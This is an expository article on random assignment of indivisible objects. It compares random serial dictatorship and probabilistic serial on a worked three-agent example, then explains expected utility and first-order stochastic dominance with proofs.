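# Expected utility behind strategyproofness and envy-freeness in random assignment

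## Random assignment, rankings and two mechanisms

The assignment problem is how to distribute n indivisible objects, such as dormitory rooms, offices, public school seats or committee places, among n people, called agents. Each agent gets one object, and no money may change hands. Each agent has a private ranking of the objects from best to worst, without ties, and cares only about the object they receive. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an outcome. In the mechanisms discussed here, the outcome is a lottery for each agent, and a random draw then determines who gets what.

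Economists commonly judge such mechanisms by two standards. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by lying about their preferences, and envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's lottery. Both definitions require agents to compare lotteries, but agents usually report only a ranking of objects. Economists usually model these comparisons with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a numerical scale of how much each object is worth to a person who faces risk. Many such scales fit the same ranking, so the meaning of each standard depends on whether it must hold for one of these scales, some of them or all of them.

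### Why lotteries

Suppose that two housemates both prefer the front room to the back room. Giving it to one of them treats two equal claims unequally. A payment could compensate the other, but the problem excludes payments. A coin toss gives each housemate the same chance of getting the front room. In *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) generalize this reason for randomizing. They argue that when objects are indivisible and there is little or no money, almost any fixed assignment is lopsided and looks unfair, and a lottery restores some symmetry. Their examples include the Oklahoma land lottery of 1901, the US communications regulator's lotteries for radio frequencies between 1981 and 1993, and the annual lottery for 50,000 US residency visas.

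Because rankings are private, a mechanism can use only what agents choose to report. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979), which opened the economic literature on the problem, grew partly out of a case where agents had reason to misreport their rankings. In 1977 Harvard College began to give priority to first choices when it placed first-year students in its residential houses. It went through the students in random order, giving each their first-choice house if places remained, and then turned to second choices. A student whose favorite house was popular could do better by listing a less popular second choice first, and Harvard administrators believed that many students did so.

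### The assignment matrix

A random assignment, or assignment matrix, represents an outcome as a table with one row for each agent and one column for each object. Each entry is the probability that the agent in that row receives the object in that column, so each row is one agent's lottery. Every row sums to 1 because each agent gets exactly one object, and every column sums to 1 because each object goes to exactly one agent. For the two housemates, all four entries are 1/2. If every entry is 0 or 1, the assignment is deterministic.

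*Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms Under Various Preferences* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2017) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three agents share three objects, a, b and c, and rank them as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | a | c |

Agents 1 and 2 compete for a. Agent 3 wants b, which is agent 2's fallback, while agent 1 would fall back on c.

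### Random serial dictatorship

Random serial dictatorship (RSD), also called random priority, has two steps:

1. Draw an order of the agents, with every order equally likely.
2. Let the agents choose in that order, each taking the best object that remains.

Three agents can stand in six orders, so each order has probability 1/6.

| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
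| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a goes to agent 2, so c | a | b |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Counting the entries in each column gives the matrix. Agent 1 receives a in three orders and c in the other three, so its lottery over a, b and c is (1/2, 0, 1/2). Agent 2 receives a in three orders, b in one and c in two, which gives (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Agent 3 receives c in the first order, because the other two have already taken a and b, and b in the other five, which gives (0, 5/6, 1/6).

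The same count works for any number of agents, but the number of orders grows very fast, reaching 3,628,800 for ten agents. Hosseini and colleagues note that computing RSD's probabilities is #P-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such counting problems. The organizer can still run RSD by drawing one random order, without computing the matrix.

### Probabilistic serial

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, introduced the main alternative to RSD, the probabilistic serial mechanism (PS). PS first computes the matrix of probabilities and then draws an assignment. It treats each object as a cake of size 1, whose slices are probabilities of receiving the object. At every moment from time 0 to time 1, each agent eats at speed 1 from their favorite object among those that have not run out. The amount of an object that an agent has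 eaten by time 1 is the agent's probability of receiving it.

In the example the eating goes through three phases.

| Time | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a | a | b |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | c | b | b |
| 3/4 to 1 | c | c | c |

Agents 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2, having eaten half of it each. By then agent 3 has eaten half of b. Agent 1 now moves to c, and agent 2 joins agent 3 on b. Together they finish b at time 3/4, with agent 2 having eaten 1/4 of it and agent 3 having eaten 3/4. Agent 1 has meanwhile eaten 1/4 of c. All three share the rest of c equally until time 1, so agent 1 ends with 1/2 of c and agents 2 and 3 with 1/4 each.

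The two mechanisms thus produce these matrices from the same reports:

| Agent | RSD: a | RSD: b | RSD: c | PS: a | PS: b | PS: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Agent 1 gets the same lottery under both mechanisms. Agent 2 does better under PS, which gives it 1/12 more probability of b, its second choice, and 1/12 less of c, its last. Agent 3 does better under RSD, which gives it 1/12 more probability of b and 1/12 less of c.

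### From a matrix to an actual assignment

The objects still have to be assigned at random using the probabilities in the PS matrix, and the agents' draws can't be independent. If agents 1 and 2 drew independently from their own rows, there would be a 1/4 chance that both get object *a*. The draws must be coordinated so that each object goes to exactly one agent and each agent keeps the probabilities in their row.

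This is always possible by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. Any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of actual assignments, so a single assignment for everyone can be drawn using the weights as probabilities. Garrett Birkhoff proved the theorem in 1946 and John von Neumann gave another proof in 1953. Hylland and Zeckhauser had worked out a closely related method before readers of a draft pointed them to the earlier results.

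Their method looks for a loop of fractional entries, moving along a row, then along a column, and so on until the path closes. In the PS matrix, agent 2's shares of b and c and agent 3's shares of c and b form such a loop. Suppose that the organizer adds 1/4 to agent 2's share of b and to agent 3's share of c, and takes 1/4 from agent 2's share of c and agent 3's share of b. Every row and column still sums to 1, and agent 2's share of c has fallen to zero. The opposite shift, also of 1/4, removes agent 2's share of b and agent 3's share of c. A fair coin decides between the two shifts, so on average no probability changes. (Where the two possible shifts differ in size, the organizer weights the coin to keep the average change at zero.)

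After the first shift, every agent has two objects left, each with probability 1/2, and another coin toss gives agents 1, 2 and 3 either a, b, c or c, a, b, respectively. After the second shift, agent 3 is certain to get b, and a coin toss decides whether agent 1 or agent 2 gets a, while the other gets c. Multiplying the probabilities of the coin tosses gives the whole lottery. The last column shows how often the six orders of RSD lead to each of these assignments.

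| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Probability under PS | Probability under RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| a | c | b | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| c | a | b | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In this example, both mechanisms randomize over the same three assignments, and PS differs only in shifting a probability of 1/12 from the second to the first.

Under RSD, participants can watch the organizer draw the order and then make their own choices. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, count this transparency among the reasons for RSD's wide use, since participants may otherwise suspect hidden selection. By contrast, the draw behind PS can be complicated, and the eating procedure does not specify it. Budish and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no case of PS being used in practice.

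### Before and after the draw

An agent can judge the outcome ex ante (before the draw, when each agent holds a lottery) or ex post (after the draw, when each agent holds an object). The housemates' coin toss treats them equally ex ante, but ex post one has the front room and the other wants it. No mechanism can prevent ex post envy when two people want the same object most, so envy-freeness in random assignment is normally required of lotteries.

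The matrix contains everything that matters to the agents ex ante, but it can hide differences ex post. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, give an example with four agents. Agents 1 and 2 share the ranking a, b, c, d, while agents 3 and 4 share the ranking b, a, d, c. In the matrix, agents 1 and 4 each have an even chance of a or c, and agents 2 and 3 each have an even chance of b or d. Two different coin tosses produce it:

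| Coin toss | Heads (agents 1, 2, 3, 4) | Tails (agents 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, d, c | c, d, b, a |
| Second | a, d, b, c | c, b, d, a |

Each agent's probabilities are the same with either coin. After the first coin is tossed, no exchange of objects could help one agent without hurting another, but after the second, agents 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping, whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, agent 2 holds d and prefers c, while agent 4 holds c and prefers d.

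### Why designers ask for rankings

RSD and PS are both ordinal mechanisms, meaning that they use only the agents' rankings. Cardinal mechanisms, such as the one Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed, use reported utilities. Most mechanisms used in practice collect only rankings, according to Basteck and Ehlers (2026) in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*.

The usual reason for asking only for rankings is simplicity. A student can easily say that one dormitory is better than another. It is harder to say what chance of the best dormitory would be worth giving up a guaranteed place in the second best, and reporting utilities means answering every question of that sort. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez call it unrealistic in most applications to expect people to reveal preferences over lotteries, and they see RSD's reliance on rankings as a major reason for its popularity. Hylland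 and Zeckhauser were more hopeful. They conceded that participants would not know what a utility function is, but thought that careful questions could overcome this. They worried more that people would not make the effort and might lump together everything below their top three positions.

Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, observes that simplicity is only an informal argument. It is easy to devise a mechanism that makes people choose between lotteries, and a designer who rules out all such mechanisms gives something up. The information that rankings omit also still matters to the agents.

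Under RSD, for example, agent 2, who ranks the objects a, b, c, has a 1/2 chance of a, a 1/6 chance of b and a 1/3 chance of c. Agent 3 has no chance of a, a 5/6 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. Agent 2 therefore has a better chance of getting their first choice than they would with agent 3's lottery, but twice the risk of getting their last. Agent 2 would prefer their own lottery if they value a much more than b and see little difference between b and c, but would prefer agent 3's if they like a and b almost equally and c much less. They would report the same ranking in both cases, so we can't tell from the ranking whether agent 2 envies agent 3.

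## From a ranking to expected utility over lotteries

Agent 2's ranking (a, then b, then c) is not enough to tell whether they would prefer agent 3's lottery under RSD to their own. Expected utility theory fills this gap by assuming that agents can also rank lotteries, and do so consistently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Hylland and Zeckhauser adopted it for the assignment problem, so each person in their model values a lottery over jobs at its expected utility.

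According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, although the theory also works with a person's degrees of belief. Objective chances suit random assignment because the mechanism fixes the probabilities once agents have reported their preferences.

### The four axioms

The theory rests on four conditions, or axioms. The version in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, comes to the following for lotteries K, L and M over objects:

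- Completeness: the agent finds K at least as good as L, or L at least as good as K.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds K at least as good as L, and L at least as good as M, they find K at least as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers K to L, they still prefer K after the same chance of M is added to both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers K to L and L to M, some mixture of K and M is better than L, and some other mixture of K and M is worse than L.

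The theory also assumes that only the final probabilities matter. Two coin tosses that together give a 1/4 chance of object a are worth the same as a single draw with a 1/4 chance of a.

Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. Someone who would risk getting c instead of b for any chance of a, however small, violates it. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, and people in experiments often violate it, but it is the main reason preferences over lotteries take the expected-utility form.

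For example, agent 2's own RSD lottery over a, b and c is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), and agent 3's is (0, 5/6, 1/6). Both include a 1/6 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. By independence, agent 2 can ignore this shared part, which makes up a third of each lottery. In the remaining two thirds, agent 3's lottery always gives b, while agent 2's gives a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. So agent 2 prefers their own lottery exactly when they prefer a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of c to getting b for certain.

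### Building the utility scale

We can ask agent 2 the same question with other odds, offering a choice between b for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. When p is 0 they choose b, and when p is 1 they choose the lottery. Independence implies that raising p always improves the lottery, and continuity implies that the lottery can't jump from worse than b to better than b. So agent 2 is indifferent between the two at exactly one value of p.

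That value is the utility of b on a scale where a is worth 1 and c is worth 0. With three objects, it is the only number left to find, and we call it the middle value, t. Each agent has their own t, the utility of the object they rank second, which is c for agent 1 and a for agent 3.

The middle value is enough to evaluate any lottery over the three objects. Agent 2 is indifferent between b and a lottery that gives a with probability t and c otherwise, so we can replace b with that lottery. In agent 2's own RSD lottery, the 1/6 chance of b becomes an extra t/6 chance of a, so the whole lottery is as good as one that gives a with probability 1/2 + t/6 and c otherwise. By the same substitution, agent 2 finds agent 3's lottery as good as one that gives a with probability 5t/6 and c otherwise. Since only a and c remain, agent 2 prefers the lottery with the higher chance of a.

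The two chances are equal when 1/2 + t/6 = 5t/6, which gives t = 3/4. Agent 2 is indifferent at that value, as we would expect from the simple question about b. They prefer their own lottery when t is below 3/4, but when t is above 3/4 they prefer agent 3's and so envy agent 3.

The same substitution works for any number of objects. Each object's utility is the chance of the best object, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent finds exactly as good as the object itself. If an agent's row of the matrix gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₘ to objects with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₘ, the lottery's expected utility is

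p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function such that, for any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Conversely, the preferences of anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the averaging comes simply from swapping equally good lotteries for one another and then applying the ordinary rules of probability.

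On the scale from 0 to 1, the three agents value their own lotteries as follows. In each row, t is that agent's middle value.

| Agent | Expected utility under RSD | Expected utility under PS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 + t/2 | 1/2 + t/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 + t/6 | 1/2 + t/4 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

Agent 3's values don't depend on t, because agent 3 never receives their second choice, a, under either mechanism.

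### Why the scale is unique, apart from its zero and its unit

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst objects was arbitrary. Other numbers would work equally well, but only if they keep the objects spaced in the same proportions. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

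To prove it, suppose that expected utility with either of two functions, u and v, correctly describes one agent's preferences over lotteries. Take any object x, and let s be the chance of the best object, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent finds exactly as good as x. Then

u(x) = s·u(best) + (1 − s)·u(worst), and

v(x) = s·v(best) + (1 − s)·v(worst).

The number s is the same in both lines because it comes from the agent's preferences. Solving the first line for s gives

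s = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

Putting this into the second line gives v(x) = A·u(x) + B, where

A = [v(best) − v(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] and B = v(worst) − A·u(worst).

A is positive because the best object has a higher value than the worst under both functions. Neither A nor B depends on x, so the same conversion applies to every object, as required.

Conversely, any such conversion preserves the agent's preferences. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so changing every utility from u to A·u + B, with A > 0, changes the lottery's expected utility in the same way and keeps any two lotteries in the same order. This is why Hylland and Zeckhauser could leave the zero and unit of each person's scale unspecified.

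The conversion doesn't preserve ratios of expected utilities. Suppose agent 2's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 1. The utility of b lies 8/9 of the way from c's to a's, so t = 8/9. On the scale from 0 to 1, agent 2's expected utility from agent 3's RSD lottery is about 1.14 times that from agent 2's own. On the original scale, it is about 1.12 times as high. Agent 2 prefers agent 3's lottery in both cases, but the ratio depends on where zero is on the scale.

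Sums across agents are even less reliable, because each agent's scale can change separately. Hosseini and colleagues give one example in which the three agents' total expected utility is higher under PS, and another in which it is higher under RSD. In both, agents 1 and 2 have utilities of 10, 9 and 1 for their first, second and last choices. Agent 3's utilities are 10, 6 and 4 in the first example and 10, 9 and 1 in the second. Since agent 3 never receives their second choice, only the gap between first and last matters, and it widens from 6 to 9. Moving from RSD to PS raises agent 2's expected utility by 2/3 in both examples, but lowers agent 3's by 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second. The total therefore rises in the first example and falls in the second because agent 3's scale has stretched, and agent 3's choices among lotteries can't establish which scale is right. The philosopher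 Hilary Greaves argues more generally, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, that the sum is not well defined unless something outside the theory links the scales.

### All the utility functions behind one ranking

A utility function is consistent with a ranking if it gives a higher number to every higher-ranked object. Setting the first choice's utility to 1 and the last choice's to 0 removes duplicates that differ only in their zero point and unit. With three objects, only the second choice's utility, t, can then vary, and it can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. An agent with t close to 0 cares almost entirely about getting their first choice, while an agent with t close to 1 cares almost entirely about avoiding their last.

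The following utilities all fit agent 2's ranking. The first and last rows use numbers from Hosseini and colleagues, and the second uses Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of three jobs with utilities 0, 100 and 42.

| Utilities of a, b, c | Middle value t | Agent 2's own RSD lottery | Agent 3's RSD lottery, valued by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100, 42, 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
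| 4, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

(The last two columns use the scale from 0 to 1.)

The middle value also works as a rate of exchange. An agent with t = 0.42 would accept losing 42 percentage points of their first choice and 58 of their last in return for 100 more points of their second. The same rate applies to smaller trades, whichever lottery the agent starts from. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2026), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, show this in a diagram where every lottery over three objects is a point in a triangle. Lotteries that the agent finds equally good lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. A different t changes the slope of the lines without changing the ranking of the objects.

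With four objects there are two free numbers. If the ranking is a, b, c, d, we can write x for the utility of b and y for the utility of c, with 1 > x > y > 0. The possible pairs (x, y) fill a triangle covering half of the unit square. A comparison between lotteries may now depend on both numbers. For instance, an agent prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of a or d if x + y > 1. The line x + y = 1 divides the triangle in two, just as the threshold of 3/4 divided the possible utilities for agent 2.

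In general, with m objects, m − 2 utilities are free to vary between 1 and 0, as long as they decrease down the ranking. An ordinal mechanism collects none of these numbers. Heo and colleagues write that a planner who sees only rankings "cannot distinguish" between the utility functions consistent with them, and so has to judge an assignment against a set of possible preferences.

### What the middle value measures

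Suppose agent 2's middle value is 0.9. They would then choose b for certain over an 85% chance of a and a 15% chance of c. They may like b almost as much as a, or they may find b only moderately good but hate to risk getting c. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about which of these the utility number reflects.

The view that utility reflects strength of preference goes back to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the intuition with fruit. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the possible gain over the strawberry seems to balance the possible loss, so the strawberry seems to lie halfway between the other two. But someone who dislikes risk might turn down the gamble even if the gain were larger than the loss.

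On the opposing view, the number describes only how a person chooses under risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, trace this view to the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage and call it orthodox among decision theorists. Daniel Ellsberg argued similarly in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility was a different quantity from the measurable satisfaction that earlier economists had called by the same name.

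The disagreement became sharpest over the work of the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if each person's preferences and society's overall evaluation satisfy the axioms, and society prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for no one, then the overall evaluation is a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, each on a suitable scale. He took this as a defense of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

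The economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of well-being, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 fit an agent's ranking of a, b and c, but so do their squares, 1, 0.81 and 0. Only the first set, when averaged by probability, predicts the agent's choices among lotteries. Sen and Weymark saw no reason why a measure of well-being should have that property. Sen granted that such numbers were "of obvious importance for predicting individual or social choice under uncertainty". Harsanyi replied that anyone who used these numbers to evaluate policies but refused to call them welfare was engaged in a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

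Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, returned to the dispute after the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi. Weymark conceded that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think it gave a compelling moral reason to treat utility numbers as amounts of welfare.

Greaves thinks the argument is about words. Everyone can agree which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, when people could say which of two lives was better but had no agreed way to measure by how much. If so, Harsanyi was free to give the word a precise meaning, and there was no independent fact about amounts of well-being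 for him to get wrong. This defense depends on a claim about what earlier writers meant, which Greaves makes only tentatively.

A third position, taken in *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025), is that utility combines a person's welfare with their attitude to risks in welfare. Many economists have thought that expected utility theory makes the two impossible to separate. Menahem Yaari wrote in 1987 that the theory leaves attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together".

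Alaoui and Penta disagree, and describe what it would take to separate them. They imagine a second good that serves as a yardstick. When nothing is uncertain, a person's trade-offs between money and the yardstick show how much each extra dollar is worth to them. Call this value f. The amount of the yardstick good that a person holds must also have no effect on which money gambles they accept. Under these conditions the person's utility is g(f), where g is either a straight line or the curve

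g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α.

The number α measures the person's attitude to risk itself. They dislike risk if α is positive and are neutral if α = 0, which gives the straight line.

For our three objects, this means that two people can differ in how much they like b but have the same middle value t, and so rank every lottery over a, b and c in the same way. Suppose both value a at 1 and c at 0 in units of the yardstick. The first person values b at 3/4 and is neutral toward risk, so their t is 3/4. The second values b at 1/2 but dislikes risk, with α at about 2.2, so their t is g(1/2)/g(1), which is also 3/4.

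The assignment problem has no yardstick for risk aversion. With money, we can call people risk-averse if they prefer $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because $50 is the average of the two amounts. The front room and the back room have no average. We could treat each step down the ranking as equally large, so that a t above 1/2 would count as risk aversion, but that would assume the strengths of preference we wanted to measure. A researcher could ask how much money or free time each room is worth to a person, but the assignment problem doesn't include that information. Agents receive one object each and make no payments, so we can infer t from their preferences over lotteries, but not how much of it reflects strength of preference and how much reflects attitude to risk.

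Strategyproofness and envy-freeness depend only on which lotteries an agent prefers, so we don't need to know where t comes from. The two people with t = 3/4 would envy the same lotteries and gain from the same lies.

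## When all utility functions behind a ranking agree

Whether agent 2 prefers their own RSD lottery to agent 3's depends on their middle value, t. Other comparisons have the same result for every t. For example, PS gives agent 2 a higher chance of b and a lower chance of c than RSD does, which anyone who ranks b above c would prefer. First-order stochastic dominance identifies such cases from the ranking alone.

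According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea date back to 1932, but economists and statisticians did not develop it widely until 1969–1970. Cho (2012), in *Probabilistic Assignment*, credits Bogomolnaia and Moulin with bringing it to random assignment and notes that Allan Gibbard had in effect used it in 1977 to study voting by lottery.

### Comparing the chances of a top-k object

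Given an agent's ranking of the objects, lottery p stochastically dominates lottery q if, for every k, p gives the agent at least as high a chance as q of getting one of their top k objects. To check this, we add up each lottery's probabilities from the top of the ranking down and compare the running totals. With three objects, we compare only two totals, the chance of the first choice and the chance of the first or second choice, because the third total is always 1.

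Agent 2 ranks the objects a, b, c, so three of the lotteries from the example have these totals:

| Lottery, judged by agent 2's ranking | Chance of a | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's own under PS | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Agent 2's own under RSD | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Agent 3's under RSD | 0 | 5/6 |

Agent 2's PS lottery dominates their RSD lottery because it gives the same chance of a and a higher chance of a or b. Neither agent 2's nor agent 3's RSD lottery dominates the other, because agent 2's gives a higher chance of a and agent 3's gives a higher chance of avoiding c.

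Whether one lottery dominates another depends on whose ranking we use. Agent 3 ranks the objects b, a, c. By that ranking, agent 3's RSD lottery has totals of 5/6 and 5/6, while agent 2's has 1/6 and 2/3. Agent 3's lottery therefore dominates agent 2's by agent 3's ranking, although the two lotteries are incomparable by agent 2's ranking.

When one lottery dominates another, we can use a single random number to draw an object from each so that the dominating lottery's object is always at least as good. For example, suppose that a number between 0 and 1 decides what agent 2 gets under each mechanism. Under PS, agent 2 gets a if the number is below 1/2, b if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and c if it is higher. Under RSD, the cutoffs are 1/2 and 2/3. The two objects differ only when the number is between 2/3 and 3/4, where PS gives b and RSD gives c, which agent 2 likes less. Aziz, Gaspers and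 colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for agents who receive several whole objects each: one bundle dominates another of the same size exactly when we can pair off their objects so that the agent likes the first bundle's object at least as much in every pair.

### The equivalence theorem

The main reason economists use stochastic dominance is its link to expected utility:

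**Lottery p stochastically dominates lottery q exactly when every utility function consistent with the ranking gives p at least as much expected utility as q.**

To prove it, number the m objects from best to worst, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ. Write P₁, P₂, … for the running totals of p, so that Pₖ is its chance of a top-k object, and Q₁, Q₂, … for those of q. The probability of getting exactly object k is Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁, so the expected utility of p is

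P₁u₁ + (P₂ − P₁)u₂ + … + (Pₘ − Pₘ₋₁)uₘ.

Each total appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for Pₘ, which is 1. Collecting the terms gives

uₘ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)Pₘ₋₁.

In words, the agent is sure of at least the worst object's utility. With probability Pₖ, the agent gets object k or better, which adds the utility gap between object k and the next object down. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) uses the same rearrangement, known as Abel's formula for summation by parts, in a proof.

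Doing the same for q and subtracting, we get

(expected utility of p) − (expected utility of q) = (u₁ − u₂)(P₁ − Q₁) + (u₂ − u₃)(P₂ − Q₂) + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)(Pₘ₋₁ − Qₘ₋₁).

Every utility gap is positive because the utilities decrease down the ranking. If p dominates q, no difference Pₖ − Qₖ is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. This proves one direction of the theorem.

For the other direction, suppose that p doesn't dominate q. Then Qⱼ − Pⱼ = d > 0 at some position j. We need a consistent utility function that gives q more expected utility. On the scale from 0 to 1 the gaps add up to 1, so we can make every gap a tiny positive number ε except the one just below object j, which is then 1 − (m − 2)ε. Compared with q, p loses [1 − (m − 2)ε]·d at position j. It may gain at the other m − 2 positions, but two chances can't differ by more than 1, so it gains at most ε at each, or (m −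 2)ε in all. As ε shrinks, the loss approaches d and the possible gain approaches zero, so q has the higher expected utility when ε is small enough.

This function describes someone who cares almost entirely about getting one of their top j objects and is nearly indifferent about which one. The utilities must differ slightly because agents in the assignment problem have no ties. If ties were allowed, we could use a simpler step function, with a utility of exactly 1 for the top j objects and 0 for the rest, and a lottery's expected utility would be its chance of a top-j object. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses step functions this way in a more general setting, and *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in $N$ Dimensions* (2025) contains a version that the proof checker Lean has verified.

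For agent 2, the two gaps are 1 − t and t. Their own RSD lottery is ahead of agent 3's by 1/2 on the chance of a and behind by 1/6 on the chance of a or b, so the difference in expected utility is

(1 − t)·1/2 − t·1/6 = 1/2 − 2t/3.

This is zero at t = 3/4, the threshold we found earlier by substituting lotteries. For the PS and RSD lotteries, the difference is (1 − t)·0 + t·1/12 = t/12, which is positive for every t.

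The middle value t can also be read as a weight. On the scale from 0 to 1, expected utility is a weighted average of the chance of getting the first choice, with weight 1 − t, and the chance of avoiding the last, with weight t. Agents with the same ranking differ only in these weights, so if one lottery gives a higher chance of both, it has higher expected utility for all of them.

Agreement also extends beyond expected utility. Cho proves that if p dominates q, an agent prefers p to q as long as their preferences over lotteries are transitive and they always like moving probability from a worse object to a better one. This is because a series of such moves turns q into p. Agent 2's RSD lottery becomes their PS lottery in just one move, a shift of 1/12 from c to b.

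### When neither lottery dominates

Stochastic dominance is a partial order. Every lottery dominates itself, two different lotteries can't dominate each other, and if K dominates L and L dominates M, then K dominates M. The order is incomplete because, in many pairs of lotteries, neither dominates the other.

If p and q are incomparable, neither dominates the other, so p is ahead at some position and behind at another. We can then use the construction in the proof twice to get two utility functions that fit the ranking. With the large gap where p is behind, q has the higher expected utility, and with the large gap where p is ahead, p does. An agent who satisfies the axioms still prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent, but we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

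When p strictly dominates q, meaning that it dominates q and the two differ, every consistent utility function gives p strictly more expected utility. This is because at least one of the differences in the formula is positive, and all the gaps are positive. Heo and colleagues state the theorem in this strict form.

They also show the possibilities in their triangle diagram. Two lines through a lottery L, one containing all lotteries with the same chance of a as L and the other all those with the same chance of c, divide the triangle into up to four regions. One region contains the lotteries that dominate L, with a higher chance of a and a lower chance of c, and the opposite region contains those that L dominates. Lotteries in the other two regions, where the chances of a and c are both higher or both lower, are incomparable with L. A third line, made up of the lotteries that an agent finds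 exactly as good as L, always runs through these two regions. When t is close to 0, it nearly coincides with the line of equal chances of a, and as t rises toward 1, it turns toward the line of equal chances of c. Each incomparable lottery lies on this third line for exactly one value of t, where the agent's preference between that lottery and L switches.

If two lotteries over m objects are drawn at random, with all lotteries equally likely, they are incomparable with probability 1 − 2/m. That is a third of pairs with three objects, half with four, and 80% with ten. With three objects, the changes in probability from the first lottery to the second sum to zero, so one object's probability moves in one direction and the other two move in the opposite direction. The lotteries are incomparable when the object that moves alone is the middle one, which happens a third of the time. For the general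 case, if the m changes are placed in a circle in the order of the ranking, exactly one starting point keeps the running totals positive until the last, which is zero. With probability 1/m, that starting point is the top of the ranking, and the second lottery dominates the first. By symmetry, the first dominates the second equally often. Lotteries produced by a mechanism are not drawn this way, so the share may be quite different in practice, but a longer ranking gives two lotteries more positions at which to cross.

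### Rankings with ties

If an agent is indifferent between some objects, a consistent utility function gives them the same number, and we compare running totals only at the end of each group of ties. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use, one lottery dominates another if, for every object, it gives at least as high a chance of getting an object at least as good as that one.

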